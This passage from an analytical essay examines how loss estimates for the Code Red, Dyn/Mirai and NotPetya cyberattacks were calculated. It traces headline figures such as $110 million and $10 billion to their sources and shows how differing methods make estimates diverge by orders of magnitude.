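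Experts still disagreed about the total. Stuart Staniford, a third researcher on the project, took his name off the paper because he thought it set the damage too low, according to Bekker. Donelan argued, perhaps not entirely seriously, that the total was too high because some people already rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year. If companies had budgeted for that, a worm that forced them to do it once more might add little cost. Anyone who agreed with him could lower the repair term and recalculate the total.

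Weaver and Paxson's model puts the damage from a worm designed to be as destructive as possible at up to $2,060 per machine. Computer Economics' average for Code Red was higher, at $2,600, even though Code Red wiped no disks and ruined no motherboards. Two of the model's four costs should therefore be close to zero for Code Red. Part of the difference could be legitimate, since a company server may have many users and the firm's total included inspections of other machines. A million machines would cost $2.06 billion at $2,060 each, or $1.04 billion at $1,040 each. At the lower figure, CAIDA's 359,000 machines would cost $373 million.

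## How losses from the 2016 Dyn attack were counted

Computer Economics estimated the damage from Code Red by multiplying the number of infected machines by a cost per machine. That method would miss most of the harm from the Dyn attack. The hijacked cameras and routers kept working, and few of their owners would have noticed the attack. Most of the losses fell on companies whose computers were working but whose customers could not reach them, because Dyn had stopped answering requests for their addresses.

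No official total for these losses appears to exist. Almost six weeks after the attack, DNS Made Easy (2016), a competitor of Dyn's, wrote that neither Dyn nor the affected sites had released an estimate. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced a guilty plea in 2020, it named several victims but gave no total. The available estimates come from software vendors, journalists and academics, who mostly counted different people's losses.

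### The $110 million

The best-known estimate, that the disruption might have cost companies up to $110 million in revenue and sales, came from John van Siclen, chief executive of the software company Dynatrace. It seems to have first appeared the day after the attack, in CNNMoney's *'Unprecedented' cyberattack involved tens of millions of IP addresses* (2016). The "about $110 million" in later accounts is therefore a guess at the upper limit.

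Dynatrace, which sells tools for monitoring website performance, was tracking more than 150 sites that day and found that the attack affected 77 of them. In an article for Digital Commerce 360, the company added that these were news, social media and hospitality sites, that their availability had dropped to 89%, and that about 20 of the top 50 retailers had also had problems. To estimate financial losses from these figures, van Siclen would also have needed each site's usual revenue, the length of its outage and some idea of what its visitors did next. Neither article explains how he arrived at $110 million, or whether that sum covers only the sites that Dynatrace monitored.

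The $110 million works out to $1.4 million for each of the 77 sites. That figure is hard to check because standard rates for the cost of an outage vary so much. Nextgov's *How Much Will Today’s Internet Outage Cost?* (2016) quoted two of them on the day of the attack. A 2014 report by the security firm Imperva Incapsula put the cost of an hour under attack at up to $20,000 for more than a third of companies. A 2012 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, gave an average of $22,000 a minute, with a range of $1 to more than $100,000 across companies. If 77 sites were down for three hours, they would lose a total of $4.6 million at $20,000 an hour, or $305 million at $22,000 a minute.

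DNS Made Easy estimated a higher total, "a couple hundred million dollars", by extrapolating from earlier outages. Its press release also advertised backup services of the kind it sold, and the figures in the release are inconsistent. The company said that dozens of top domains served by Dyn had each lost tens of millions of dollars. Two dozen domains losing $20 million each would make $480 million, more than twice the company's total. The company also cited a 20-minute outage that cost Amazon an estimated $3.75 million. At that rate, even Amazon would lose only about $34 million in three hours, and few sites sell as much as Amazon.

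### Sales lost and sales delayed

*How Much Did Recent Hacks Cost Retailers?*, an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, used annual US sales of $125 billion through Amazon to calculate that three hours of sales came to nearly $43 million. The article misprinted the daily amount as $34 million, but the correct amount, $342 million, gives $43 million for three hours. For Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, the same method gave just over $35,000. That figure covers only the fees Shopify would have earned on its merchants' sales. If the fees were 3% of each sale, a rate assumed here for illustration, the merchants would have missed about $1.2 million in sales.

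The Amazon calculation assumes that nobody could shop there for three hours and that nobody came back later to buy. The first assumption is doubtful, since many sites were slow or intermittently available rather than completely down. If Amazon had stayed 89% available, like the sites Dynatrace monitored, its missed sales would have been $4.7 million.

The second assumption is a problem with any short outage, because a shopper who can't open a website at noon can place the same order at six. One reader made this point in the comments on Slashdot's *Dyn Executive Responds To Friday's DDOS Attack*, and others objected that people who have time to think may drop an impulse purchase or buy elsewhere. Another compared the outage to a blizzard, after which shops recover some of the business they missed, but far from all of it. A purchase that moves to a rival is a loss for the first shop, but it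 shouldn't count toward a total for the whole economy, because the rival gains what the first shop lost.

So the sales an outage destroys are:

lost sales = usual sales per hour × hours × share of customers turned away × share who never return

Suppose a shop usually sells $1 million of goods an hour, or $3 million over a three-hour disruption. If 11% of its customers can't get through, it misses $330,000 in sales, but if 70% of them return later to buy, it loses only $99,000 in sales. Because the shop keeps the unsold goods, it loses only the profit on those sales. At 20 cents of profit per dollar, that is about $20,000, or 1/150 of the $3 million estimate from counting all its usual sales as lost.

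There is a little evidence about how much businesses actually lost. For *Overcoming Dyn*, Sharma (2017) interviewed a manager at DataXu, which places online advertising. DataXu had $200,000 to $300,000 at risk during the attack and lost about $4,000, or at most 2% of the amount at risk. Sharma's article is a success story on a software vendor's website, so DataXu probably did better than most. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported that traffic to the affected publishers fell by 30% to 40% during the attack. Publishers can't later sell ads for the visits they lost, though advertisers may spend leftover money on the same sites that evening.

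It is unclear whether Van Siclen subtracted purchases that customers delayed. If he did not, and customers later made even one in ten of the missing purchases, his total would fall below $100 million.

### The one victim with a stated loss

The Justice Department's plea announcement contains the only sum that a named victim is known to have given the authorities. Sony, whose PlayStation Network was the real target, estimated that its losses "included" about $2.7 million in net revenue, wording that suggests it had other costs as well. The department also listed Dyn and Southern New Hampshire University among those that lost advertising revenue or paid for repairs, but didn't say how much.

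About 41 losses the size of Sony's would add up to $110 million. That is possible with at least 77 sites affected, but many of the others probably lost less, because Sony was a large company and the attackers were targeting it. Some losses would also be hard to price. Bitsight, which rates companies' security, pointed out that firms using the customer-support service Zendesk could face a backlog of unanswered requests, and that Twitter and Spotify might have to repay advertisers.

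### The customers who left Dyn

Bitsight also looked at Dyn's own loss of business. According to Corero's *Financial Impact of Mirai DDoS Attack on Dyn Revealed in New Data*, Bitsight examined a sample of 178,000 domains, or website names, that used Dyn before the attack. More than 14,000 of them, about 8%, stopped using Dyn afterwards. Corero, which sells protection against such attacks, called this the financial impact, but Bitsight counted domains rather than dollars.

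The share of domains a provider loses can differ widely from the share of income it loses, because some customers pay far more than others. Suppose a provider serves 990 small domains at $10 a month and ten large ones at $5,000 a month, for a monthly income of $59,900. If 80 small domains leave, the provider loses 8% of its domains but only 1.3% of its income. If four large ones leave, it loses 0.4% of its domains and a third of its income.

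Dyn's most popular customers were the most likely to leave or add a second provider. *No Time for Downtime* (Haq, claffy and colleagues, 2022) used daily records of which providers each domain relied on to follow about 106,000 of Dyn's domains for 20 days. Among those in the top 100 websites, 42.9% did so, compared with 14.3% of those in the top million, according to APNIC's summary, *Industry, popularity effect if customers leave cloud providers following a DDoS attack* (2022). The top group must have been small, since 42.9% could mean three sites out of seven. Customers who only added a second provider might have kept paying Dyn as before.

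Haq and colleagues found far fewer departures than Bitsight. Only 1,836 (1.7%) of the domains they followed left Dyn, and some of those returned within the 20 days. The most likely explanation is that Haq and colleagues ignored the day of the attack and any change that lasted less than three days. According to Corero, most of the domains in Bitsight's count already used several providers and could easily redirect their traffic. Many may have dropped Dyn for a day or two and then come back. Of the roughly 17,000 domains with several providers that Haq and colleagues followed, 45 left.

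Oracle bought Dyn a month after the attack for more than $600 million, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dyn* page. Without a price from before the attack, the sale price is not enough to determine what the attack cost Dyn.

### From tens of millions of devices to 100,000

Dyn's first statement, on 22 October, mentioned "10s of millions of discrete IP addresses" associated with Mirai. CAIDA had also counted IP addresses during Code Red. Reporters didn't always distinguish IP addresses from devices. WBUR (2016), for example, described the flood as coming from tens of millions of different machines.

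On 26 October Dyn cut its estimate from "tens of millions" to at most 100,000 devices. In a statement that Tripwire quoted, Dyn executive Scott Hilton blamed the earlier count on a "retry storm". When a computer asks for a website's address and gets no answer, it asks again, so the attack caused ordinary users' machines to flood Dyn with repeated requests. Dyn at first mistook many of these machines for attackers. The count fell by a factor of at least 100 in four days, and anyone who had multiplied the first count by a cost per device would have overstated the total by the same factor.

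### What the attack cost the devices' owners

In 2018, Kim Fong, Kurt Hepler, Rohit Raghavan and Peter Rowland of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated a cost per infected device. They bought several internet-connected devices, tried to infect them with Mirai and measured how much power and bandwidth the infected ones used. Only two could still be infected, a Samsung camera and a Dreambox video recorder, according to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018). Infection raised the camera's electricity use by more than 13% on a wired connection, and the recorder's by less than 1%.

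The researchers then applied their results to a September 2016 attack that knocked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs offline for nearly four days. They estimated that the attack cost the devices' owners $323,973.75, or about $13.50 for each of 24,000 devices. Packet Storm's *Mirai DDoS Attack Against KrebsOnSecurity Cost Device Owners 300 000* listed the inputs as 77 hours of attack, with power at $0.42 an hour and bandwidth at $4,207 an hour. These must be costs for the whole botnet, because together they come to $323,971 over 77 hours, within three dollars of the published total. Electricity accounted for about $32 of that total and bandwidth for the rest.

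The total is given to the cent, but the bandwidth cost is much less certain than that. In the lab, the camera sent or received about 12 megabytes an hour, which is less than one gigabyte in 77 hours. But the attack on Krebs peaked at 620 gigabits a second. If 24,000 devices had shared that traffic evenly and kept it up for the full 77 hours, each would have sent almost 900 gigabytes. So $13.50 per device could mean nearly $15 a gigabyte at the lab rate or about 1.5 cents a gigabyte at the peak attack rate.

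Many owners probably paid nothing extra, because their internet plans had no data limit. Krebs thought the estimate was too high for this reason (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018). The researchers agreed that the cost might never appear on a bill, but said internet providers still had to carry the traffic and would probably pass on the expense. Krebs also wrote that federal prosecutors often want to see $50,000 to $100,000 in losses before they take a case, and that adding the owners' costs could help reach that amount because the victims of these attacks seldom come forward.

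The Register called the attack on Krebs "Dyn-based", although it happened a month before the attack on Dyn, so a reader could easily mistake the $323,973.75 estimate for a Dyn figure. According to the IoT Council, the Berkeley researchers estimated the cost of the Dyn attack separately. At their hourly rate for the Krebs attack, about 17.5 cents per device, the loss for 100,000 devices would be roughly $53,000 if the Dyn attack lasted three hours and $105,000 if it lasted six. The Dyn botnet was four times larger than the one that hit Krebs, but device owners' costs were lower because the attack was much shorter.

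The sums below can't be added together. The $110 million may already include Amazon's and Sony's losses, and two of the rows cover a separate attack, on Krebs's site. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, dropped him during that attack, so its "millions" are what it would have spent had it continued.

| Who lost | Method | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Online businesses | Dynatrace's chief executive, in CNNMoney; no method given | Up to $110 million |
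| Online businesses | DNS Made Easy extrapolated from past outages | "A couple hundred million dollars" |
| Amazon | PYMNTS took three hours of average sales | Nearly $43 million |
| Shopify | PYMNTS took three hours of average fees | Just over $35,000 |
| Sony | Its own estimate, reported by the U.S. Department of Justice | About $2.7 million in net revenue |
| DataXu | Its own account, in Sharma | About $4,000 |
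| Dyn | Bitsight's count of departing domains, reported by Corero | No sum; about 8% of sampled domains |
| Device owners, Dyn attack | Berkeley's hourly rate for the Krebs attack × 100,000 devices × three to six hours | $53,000 to $105,000 |
| Device owners, Krebs attack | Berkeley's lab measurements, scaled up to 24,000 devices | $323,973.75 |
| Akamai, Krebs attack | Its own estimate of the cost of continued protection, in KrebsOnSecurity | Millions of dollars, largely avoided |

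## Where NotPetya's $10 billion comes from

NotPetya's financial losses are better documented than the Dyn attack's because several of its victims were listed companies that reported their losses to shareholders. Those reports account for the growth in published totals during the first few months, but not for the $10 billion figure, which reached the public through a magazine article and is several times larger than the losses that companies have acknowledged.

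### From $592.5 million to $10 billion

The security company Cybereason kept a running total of the losses that victims reported to investors. In late summer 2017, its *NotPetya's fiscal impact* put the total at $592.5 million and listed seven companies: Maersk, Merck, FedEx, Mondelez, the software firm Nuance, and the consumer goods makers Beiersdorf and Reckitt Benckiser. Merck and FedEx had not yet given a figure, so the total came from the other five.

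Figures in Cybereason's posts add up to most of that total. Maersk had warned of a loss of $200 million to $300 million. Adding the midpoint, $250 million, to $157.1 million for Mondelez, $129 million for Reckitt and $15.4 million for Nuance gives $551.5 million. The remaining $41 million is about what €35 million was worth at the time, and Crosignani and colleagues report that €35 million of Beiersdorf's sales shifted from the second quarter to the third. If that is the source of the $41 million, Cybereason's total includes sales that were delayed rather than lost.

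Reckitt's $129 million came from a cut to its sales forecast, so it was not a reported loss either. The company had told investors that its sales would grow by 2% in 2017 instead of 3%. Cybereason's *NotPetya's fiscal impact revised* used the previous year's sales to value the missing one percent at about £100 million, or $129 million.

Cybereason raised its total to $892.5 million in September. The increase came entirely from FedEx, which had just announced a $300 million loss. Cybereason called the whole total lost revenue, but it mixed lost sales with lost profits, because FedEx's $300 million was lost operating income (revenue minus operating costs).

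After Maersk discussed its third-quarter results in November, Cybereason's *NotPetya still roils company's finances, costing organizations $1.2 billion in revenue* raised the total again. Its figures for individual companies add up to only $869 million. Merck probably accounts for much of the difference, because it had published its third-quarter results by then but was not among those companies.

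On 15 February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and said it had caused "billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia, and the Americas". The statement gave no exact sum or method. The Washington Free Beacon's report on the statement put the cost to companies at more than $1.2 billion, Cybereason's total from three months earlier.

In August 2018, Andy Greenberg wrote in the magazine Wired that NotPetya had caused more than $10 billion in total damages, according to a White House assessment. He added that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, had confirmed this to the magazine.

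| Date | Total | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Late summer 2017 | $592.5 million | Cybereason, from company statements |
| September 2017 | $892.5 million | Cybereason, after adding FedEx |
| November 2017 | $1.2 billion | Cybereason, from later company statements |
| February 2018 | "Billions of dollars" | White House statement |
| August 2018 | More than $10 billion | White House assessment, reported by Greenberg |

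The White House does not appear to have published the assessment or its method. Bossert was in a position to know its conclusion, so his confirmation is good evidence that officials estimated the damage at $10 billion. It is much weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because nobody outside the government can tell which victims the officials counted or whether they included indirect losses. Anyone resolving a forecasting question at the end of 2017 would have had only the $1.2 billion figure.

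Wired also listed the approximate losses of six companies:

| Company | Loss |
|---|---|
| Merck | $870 million |
| FedEx | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain (French building materials) | $384 million |
| Maersk | $300 million |
| Mondelez | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $129 million |
| Total | $2.271 billion |

These six account for less than a quarter of the $10 billion. Greenberg later told Rhysider, who hosts the podcast Darknet Diaries, that the public knew of these victims only because they were public companies and had to declare their damages. He thought the full list might never come out.

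Later writers have repeated the $10 billion figure with different qualifiers. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research centre, puts the losses at more than $10 billion, as Greenberg did. CyberScoop treated $10 billion as a maximum.

### FedEx: $300 million, $400 million or $1 billion

Most of the damage at FedEx was at TNT Express, its European delivery subsidiary. FedEx at first told investors that it had lost revenue and spent money on repairs, but could not yet quantify either. In September 2017 it estimated that the attack had reduced its operating results by $300 million in the quarter from June to August.

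Most of this was lost revenue, as FedEx's finance chief, Alan Graf, explained in CEP-Research's *TNT cyberattack reduces FedEx Express Q1 earnings by 300 million* (2017). Much of it came straight out of profit because TNT has to pay for its depots and vehicles whether or not they are full. Lost revenue is therefore a much better guide to lost profit at TNT than at the online shops that the Dyn attack cut off.

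The $300 million still depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the attack. Operating income in the part of FedEx that includes TNT fell by $177 million from the same quarter a year earlier, from $610 million to $433 million. FedEx attributed a larger sum to NotPetya because growth elsewhere had offset some of the loss.

FedEx estimated another $100 million for the following quarter, which brings the total to the $400 million in Wired's list. That total may be slightly low, since FedEx mentioned a "lingering impact" on revenue in the quarter after that.

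The $1 billion figure comes from an Irregular Warfare Initiative article by Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral candidate at the University of Kent. He attributed it to publicly available data without naming a source. The figure would require another $600 million in losses after November 2017. It also conflicts with the Justice Department's estimate of nearly $1 billion for TNT, the Heritage Valley hospitals and a large American drugmaker combined.

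### Merck: $260 million to $1.7 billion

Merck's lowest figure, about $260 million, is also its narrowest. It covers only the sales Merck reported losing in certain markets in 2017 because of the attack. A year later Merck added $150 million in lost sales for 2018, for a total of $410 million. Neither year's figure includes the cost of repairing the company's systems.

Crosignani and colleagues put Merck's cost for 2017 at about $670 million, including lost sales, manufacturing expenses and clean-up expenses. Wired reported $870 million without breaking it down. The extra $200 million may have been a forecast of losses in 2018.

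Merck later recovered one of its losses. In the third quarter of 2017 it borrowed doses of its Gardasil 9 vaccine from a US government stockpile, which reduced its sales by $240 million. Merck said it borrowed them partly because the attack had temporarily stopped production and partly because demand was high. By the end of the year it had returned enough doses to cut the reduction to $125 million, and in 2018 it recorded about $125 million in sales from returning the rest. An estimate of Merck's losses made in October 2017 might therefore have included $240 million that the company had recovered by the end of 2018.

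The largest figures come from Merck's insurance. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion under its property policies, according to the law firm K&L Gates' article *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. The Superior Court of New Jersey Appellate Division ruled in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023) that this exclusion did not apply to NotPetya.

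That ruling did not establish how much Merck had lost. The judges had to decide what the exclusion meant, and the size of the claim did not affect their answer. Many of the insurers had already settled, and the eight that remained were disputing about $699 million of cover, just under 40% of the total. But SC Media's headline, *Merck insurer ordered to pay $1.4B in NotPetya attack, court rules*, presented Merck's whole claim as a court award. ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim* attributed the $1.4 billion figure to Merck.

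Merck's claim is still useful evidence, because Merck had to justify it to insurers who had reason to challenge it. The total could reasonably be much higher than the $260 million in lost sales. The policies covered a wide range of losses, including corrupted data, interrupted business and extra expenses, and NotPetya had infected more than 40,000 of Merck's machines, 20,000 of them within five minutes, and taken production facilities offline. But a company also has reason to claim as much as its policies allow, and Merck's paid up to $1.75 billion once losses passed a $150 million deductible. If Merck had already subtracted the deductible, a claim of $1.4 billion would mean a gross loss of $1.55 billion.

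Johansmeyer adds $275 million from Merck's cyber insurance to the $1.4 billion and gets about $1.7 billion. The sum is correct only if the two policies covered different losses. If the $1.4 billion was Merck's entire loss, adding the cyber insurance counts part of the damage twice, as in Alder's fifth total.

| Victim | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| FedEx | $300 million | Operating income lost from June to August 2017 |
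| FedEx | $400 million | The same, plus the next quarter |
| FedEx | $1 billion | Unknown; Johansmeyer names no source |
| Merck | $260 million | Sales lost in certain markets in 2017 |
| Merck | $410 million | The same, plus lost sales in 2018 |
| Merck | $670 million | Lost sales and expenses in 2017 |
| Merck | $870 million | Not itemised by Wired |
| Merck | More than $1.4 billion | Claim under property policies |
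| Merck | $1.7 billion | Property claim plus cyber insurance |

Loss figures for other victims also changed as their accounts came in. Cybereason's figure for Nuance was only $15.4 million and covered a single quarter. Crosignani and colleagues later found that Nuance lost $68 million in revenue and spent $24 million on restoration. The total of $92 million is about six times Cybereason's figure.

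### Johansmeyer's $4.9 billion

Johansmeyer's article was about how much harm NotPetya had done to Russia itself. To estimate that, he first worked out how much of the $10 billion he could trace to known victims:

| Victims | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all victims | Up to $560 million | $0.6 billion |
| Merck | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt, Nuance and others | $1.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
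| Maersk | $300 million | $3.9 billion |
| FedEx | $1 billion | $4.9 billion |

The total depends heavily on which published figure he chose for each company. With Wired's figures of $870 million for Merck and $400 million for FedEx, it falls to $3.4 billion. The third row's $1.3 billion is also hard to check, because about $500 million of it must belong to the unnamed "others". Wired's figures for Saint-Gobain, Mondelez and Reckitt, plus $92 million for Nuance, add up to $793 million.

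Many known victims never published a loss. Johansmeyer assumed that their losses were minimal, because large listed companies and public bodies would probably have disclosed any loss big enough to matter. That is reasonable for a company like Maersk, but much less safe for private companies, which did not have to report to shareholders. A large company can also leave out a loss that is small for its size. The advertising group WPP reported a loss of about $15 million, but if some 340 other organisations had each lost as much without disclosing it, they would account for the missing $5.1 billion.

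There is no sign that so many organisations outside Ukraine suffered losses of that size. But Johansmeyer accepts the $10 billion throughout the article, which is inconsistent with his assumption that the undisclosed losses were minimal. If that assumption is right, the total was about $5 billion and the White House's assessment was double what it should have been, unless officials also counted other losses, such as those of the victims' customers.

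His estimate for Russia leaves most of the gap unexplained. He first assumed that two Russian victims, the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, had lost the same share of their revenue as Maersk (1%) and Merck (0.65%), which gave $880 million to $1.4 billion. Because neither had stopped operating, he took 20% of the lower amount, or about $180 million, and admitted that any percentage would seem arbitrary. He then scaled this up to 20 Russian victims, for a total of $245 million.

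The 0.65% rests on a misreading of Merck's $260 million, which Johansmeyer presumed was the company's loss after insurance but Merck reported as lost sales. Using Maersk's 1% alone would raise the Russian total to about $385 million. The number of victims is also doubtful. Johansmeyer started from a security firm's count of 80 companies in Russia and Ukraine and assigned 60 of them to Ukraine, but Rhysider cited a researcher who believed that NotPetya had brought down more than 300 companies in Ukraine alone. Even three times Johansmeyer's estimate, a total he considered implausibly high, would be only $735 million, and more than $4 billion of the $10 billion would still have no known victim.

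### Losses passed on to customers

The missing billions could be indirect losses, which Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure. They identified eight listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly and for which they had supply-chain data. These companies' reported costs totaled $1.8 billion. The researchers then used a commercial database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those companies.

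They compared each customer's profits with those of firms of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from a victim. Their example is two American medical equipment makers, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with Evergreen, which NotPetya did not hit. If the two firms' profits follow the same trend until 2017 and the Maersk customer's profits then fall behind, the disruption at Maersk is a likely cause. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

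In 2017 and 2018 the customers' annual profits, before interest and tax, fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison firms. That is roughly a quarter of a typical profit, since the median firm in the study earned about 5% of its assets a year. The loss was 2.9% of assets for customers with four or fewer suppliers in the victim's industry, while those with five or more showed no loss. The researchers found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. The affected firms coped by drawing on their cash and borrowing more from banks, without cutting jobs or investment.

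Crosignani and colleagues calculated from these results that the customers had lost $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion lost by the victims themselves. They called this estimate conservative and described the calculation in a footnote. Their summary statistics imply that the customers held about $9.1 trillion in assets and earned about $558 billion a year. The $7.3 billion is 1.3% of those earnings. But the study had found that earnings fell by 1.3% of assets, which would be about $118 billion a year. The published total therefore seems to apply the percentage to earnings instead of assets.

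The $118 billion isn't believable either, since it is about 65 times what the direct victims lost. The comparison appears to weight small and large customers equally, but the largest quarter held about four-fifths of the assets. If smaller firms suffered most of the fall in profits, applying the average to the largest firms would greatly exaggerate the total. The study is good evidence that customers lost money, especially those with few other suppliers, but poor evidence of how much they lost altogether.

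The 1.3% estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2.5%. Even if the $7.3 billion were calculated correctly, its interval would be about $0.7 billion to $14 billion.

The $7.3 billion shouldn't be used to fill the gap just because it brings the total close to $10 billion. The eight companies' $1.8 billion and their customers' $7.3 billion come to $9.1 billion. Saint-Gobain, which the researchers had to leave out for lack of data, adds $384 million, and Ukraine adds $560 million, for a total of about $10.04 billion.

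This is probably a coincidence. The study came out in 2020, two years after Greenberg's article, so the White House can't have relied on it, and no published account says that officials counted customers' losses. The study also measures how far the customers fell behind other firms, not how much the world economy lost. If a Maersk customer lost an order to a competitor in the comparison group, the competitor's gain would increase the measured loss instead of offsetting it.

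### Ukraine's share

Ukraine was the target of the attack and had 75% of the infections, according to an ESET finding that Johansmeyer cites. Axios, crediting ESET, put Ukraine's share of the damage at 80%, but that figure was probably a share of infections too. An antivirus company can count the infections its software detects, but it cannot see what each one costs the victim.

The usual estimate of Ukraine's loss, up to $560 million, is poorly supported. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traced it to Oleksandr Danyliuk, then the finance minister, who said the damage might reach 0.5% of Ukraine's GDP. The scholar Lennart Maschmeyer had taken this statement from a Ukrainian news site, which had reported it from an Associated Press article that no longer seems to be available. Johansmeyer found no explanation of how Danyliuk had arrived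 at the percentage.

Johansmeyer suggested that the loss could have been as low as $200 million. This figure is also inferred rather than measured. Insurance scholars had proposed 0.2% of GDP as the threshold for a significant cyberattack, and Johansmeyer thought NotPetya must have been at least that serious for Ukraine.

The true loss could also be higher than the minister's maximum. GDP measures what a country produces, so it can miss the destruction of things that already exist. A company that loses ten years of records is poorer, but its output may recover within a week, and the money it spends on new computers may add to GDP. Greenberg told Rhysider that NotPetya had shut down 22 Ukrainian banks and hit six power companies, two airports, four hospitals in Kyiv and nearly every government agency. Unlike Merck and Maersk, few of these organizations would have reported a loss to foreign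 shareholders.

Still, Ukraine's loss can't have been 80% of $10 billion. That would be $8 billion, or about 7% of the country's GDP, 14 times the finance minister's highest guess. If $560 million were 80% of the worldwide damage, the total would be $700 million, less than Wired's figure for Merck alone.

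## Why the figures differ by orders of magnitude

The headline figures for the four outbreaks range from $100,000 to $10 billion. Some of that gap is real, because NotPetya did far more harm than the Morris worm. Estimates for a single outbreak also differ widely because estimators use different methods.

### The gap between outbreaks

Most damage estimates fit one formula, in which a unit can be a computer, a site or a company:

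total = affected units × cost per unit + losses passed on to others

Stoll's estimate for the Morris worm was $640,000, based on 2,000 machines at $320 each. Computer Economics' estimate for Code Red was $2.6 billion, based on a million machines at $2,600 each. The second total is about 4,060 times the first because the number of machines is 500 times as large and the cost per machine is about eight times as large. Much of the difference in the number of machines is real, since even by CAIDA's lower count, Code Red infected about six times as many machines in one day as the whole internet had in 1988.

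The actual cost per machine also rose. By 2017 companies ran factories and ports on their networks, and unlike the Morris worm, NotPetya destroyed data. Merck had more than 40,000 infected machines and lost about $260 million in sales in 2017. That is up to $6,500 per machine, not counting repairs, or about 20 times the $320 assumed for the Morris worm.

The factor of 100,000 between the headline figures exaggerates the difference because it compares the lowest estimate for the Morris worm with the highest for NotPetya. The ratio is only 23 if we use McAfee's $97 million for the Morris worm and, for NotPetya, the $2.27 billion lost by the six companies on Wired's list. That ratio understates the difference, since McAfee's total was probably too high and Wired's list was incomplete. But both ratios compare the same two outbreaks, so the gap between them comes entirely from the choice of estimates.

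### Six choices within one outbreak

Each row below takes one case and changes one choice:

| Choice | Case | Lower figure | Higher figure | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose losses count | Dyn attack | $2.7 million (Sony, the target) | $110 million (all online businesses) | 41 |
| How to count units | Code Red | 143,000 (most addresses active at once) | 2 million (all addresses in two weeks) | 14 |
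| Gross or net of insurance | NotPetya, Merck only | $150 million (net, if insurers paid in full) | $1.55 billion (gross) | 10 |
| Whether lost staff time is a cost | Code Red | $1.1 billion | $2.6 billion | 2.4 |
| Date of the estimate | NotPetya, Cybereason's totals | $592.5 million (late summer 2017) | $1.2 billion (November 2017) | 2 |
| Price level | NotPetya | $10 billion (2017 prices) | $11.9 billion (adjusted for inflation) | 1.2 |

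The figures differ most because estimators count different people's losses. According to the economics site VoxEU, there is no shared definition of the cost of a cyberattack, and most studies count only the businesses that hackers hit directly. This can leave out most of the damage. The consultancy KPMG modelled a hypothetical week-long attack on Britain's railways, in which Network Rail, which runs the tracks, would lose £123 million, according to the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood. Delays would cost passengers £281.3 million, and the wider economy could lose up to £1.397 billion in output. The total of up to £1.8 billion is about 15 times Network Rail's loss.

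Customers can bear large losses even when the attacked company keeps operating. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) estimates the cost of a breach from what identity theft costs the people whose records leaked, including lost time and health care. Its upper estimate for the breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax is $1.72 billion, more than double the settlement.

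The insurance row assumes that Merck had already subtracted its $150 million deductible from its $1.4 billion claim and that the insurers paid the claim in full. Some of them settled, possibly for less, so Merck's net loss was probably higher than $150 million.

The Congressional Research Service argued in its 2004 report that lost productivity is generally not an added cost in dollars. Leaving it out reduces the Code Red estimate from $2.6 billion to $1.1 billion. The lower figure still includes technicians' hours, so excluding all salaried time would reduce it further.

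An estimate's date affects the figure more when the method also changes. In a 2017 article, the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck put NotPetya's economic losses at an estimated $850 million, about a twelfth of the White House's later figure.

Inflation contributes the least to the differences. The $11.9 billion figure in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* matches $10 billion after six years of 3% annual inflation. Even over the 35 years from 1988 to 2023, that rate would multiply the Morris worm's damage by only 2.8.

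When several of these choices affect the same estimate, their factors multiply. For Code Red, the lower count and the cost without lost productivity give 143,000 × $1,100, or $157 million. The higher count and the full cost give 2 million × $2,600, or $5.2 billion, which is 33 times as much.

Agreeing on definitions would remove much of the spread. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues this about estimates of catastrophic cyber losses. Some of them cover insured losses and others all losses, and some cover one year and others five. After adjusting for such differences, the estimates may vary by no more than a factor of ten.

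Even a single estimator's range for one event can span more than an order of magnitude. KPMG put the cost of a three-day outage in online banking at £5.5 million to £231 million, according to the technology news site DIGIT, so the top of the range was 42 times the bottom. For a one-day disruption of video streaming, the top was 70 times the bottom.

### When one answer adds $10 billion

Estimating a national or worldwide total requires extrapolating from the victims who report their losses. The Congressional Research Service found no standard method for this and called the evidence behind the worldwide totals "anecdotal". In a 2003 survey it examined, conducted by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI among 530 American organisations, three-quarters of respondents reported financial losses, but only 47% could quantify them. The organisations had also chosen to take part, so their answers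 could not support a national estimate.

The estimates differed even on the trend. Between 1997 and 2003, annual losses doubled according to that survey, quadrupled according to Computer Economics and grew a hundredfold according to Mi2g. The three measured different things, since Mi2g included damaged reputations and falling share prices, but that alone may not explain the gap.

Florêncio and Herley (2011) showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that one answer can distort a loss estimate when survey results are scaled up to a population. If 1,000 people answer a survey meant to represent 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

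The US Federal Trade Commission estimated losses of $15.6 billion from a survey of identity theft it ran in 2006. Two of the nearly 5,000 answers would have added $37.3 billion, but the commission discarded them because they did not appear to describe identity theft.

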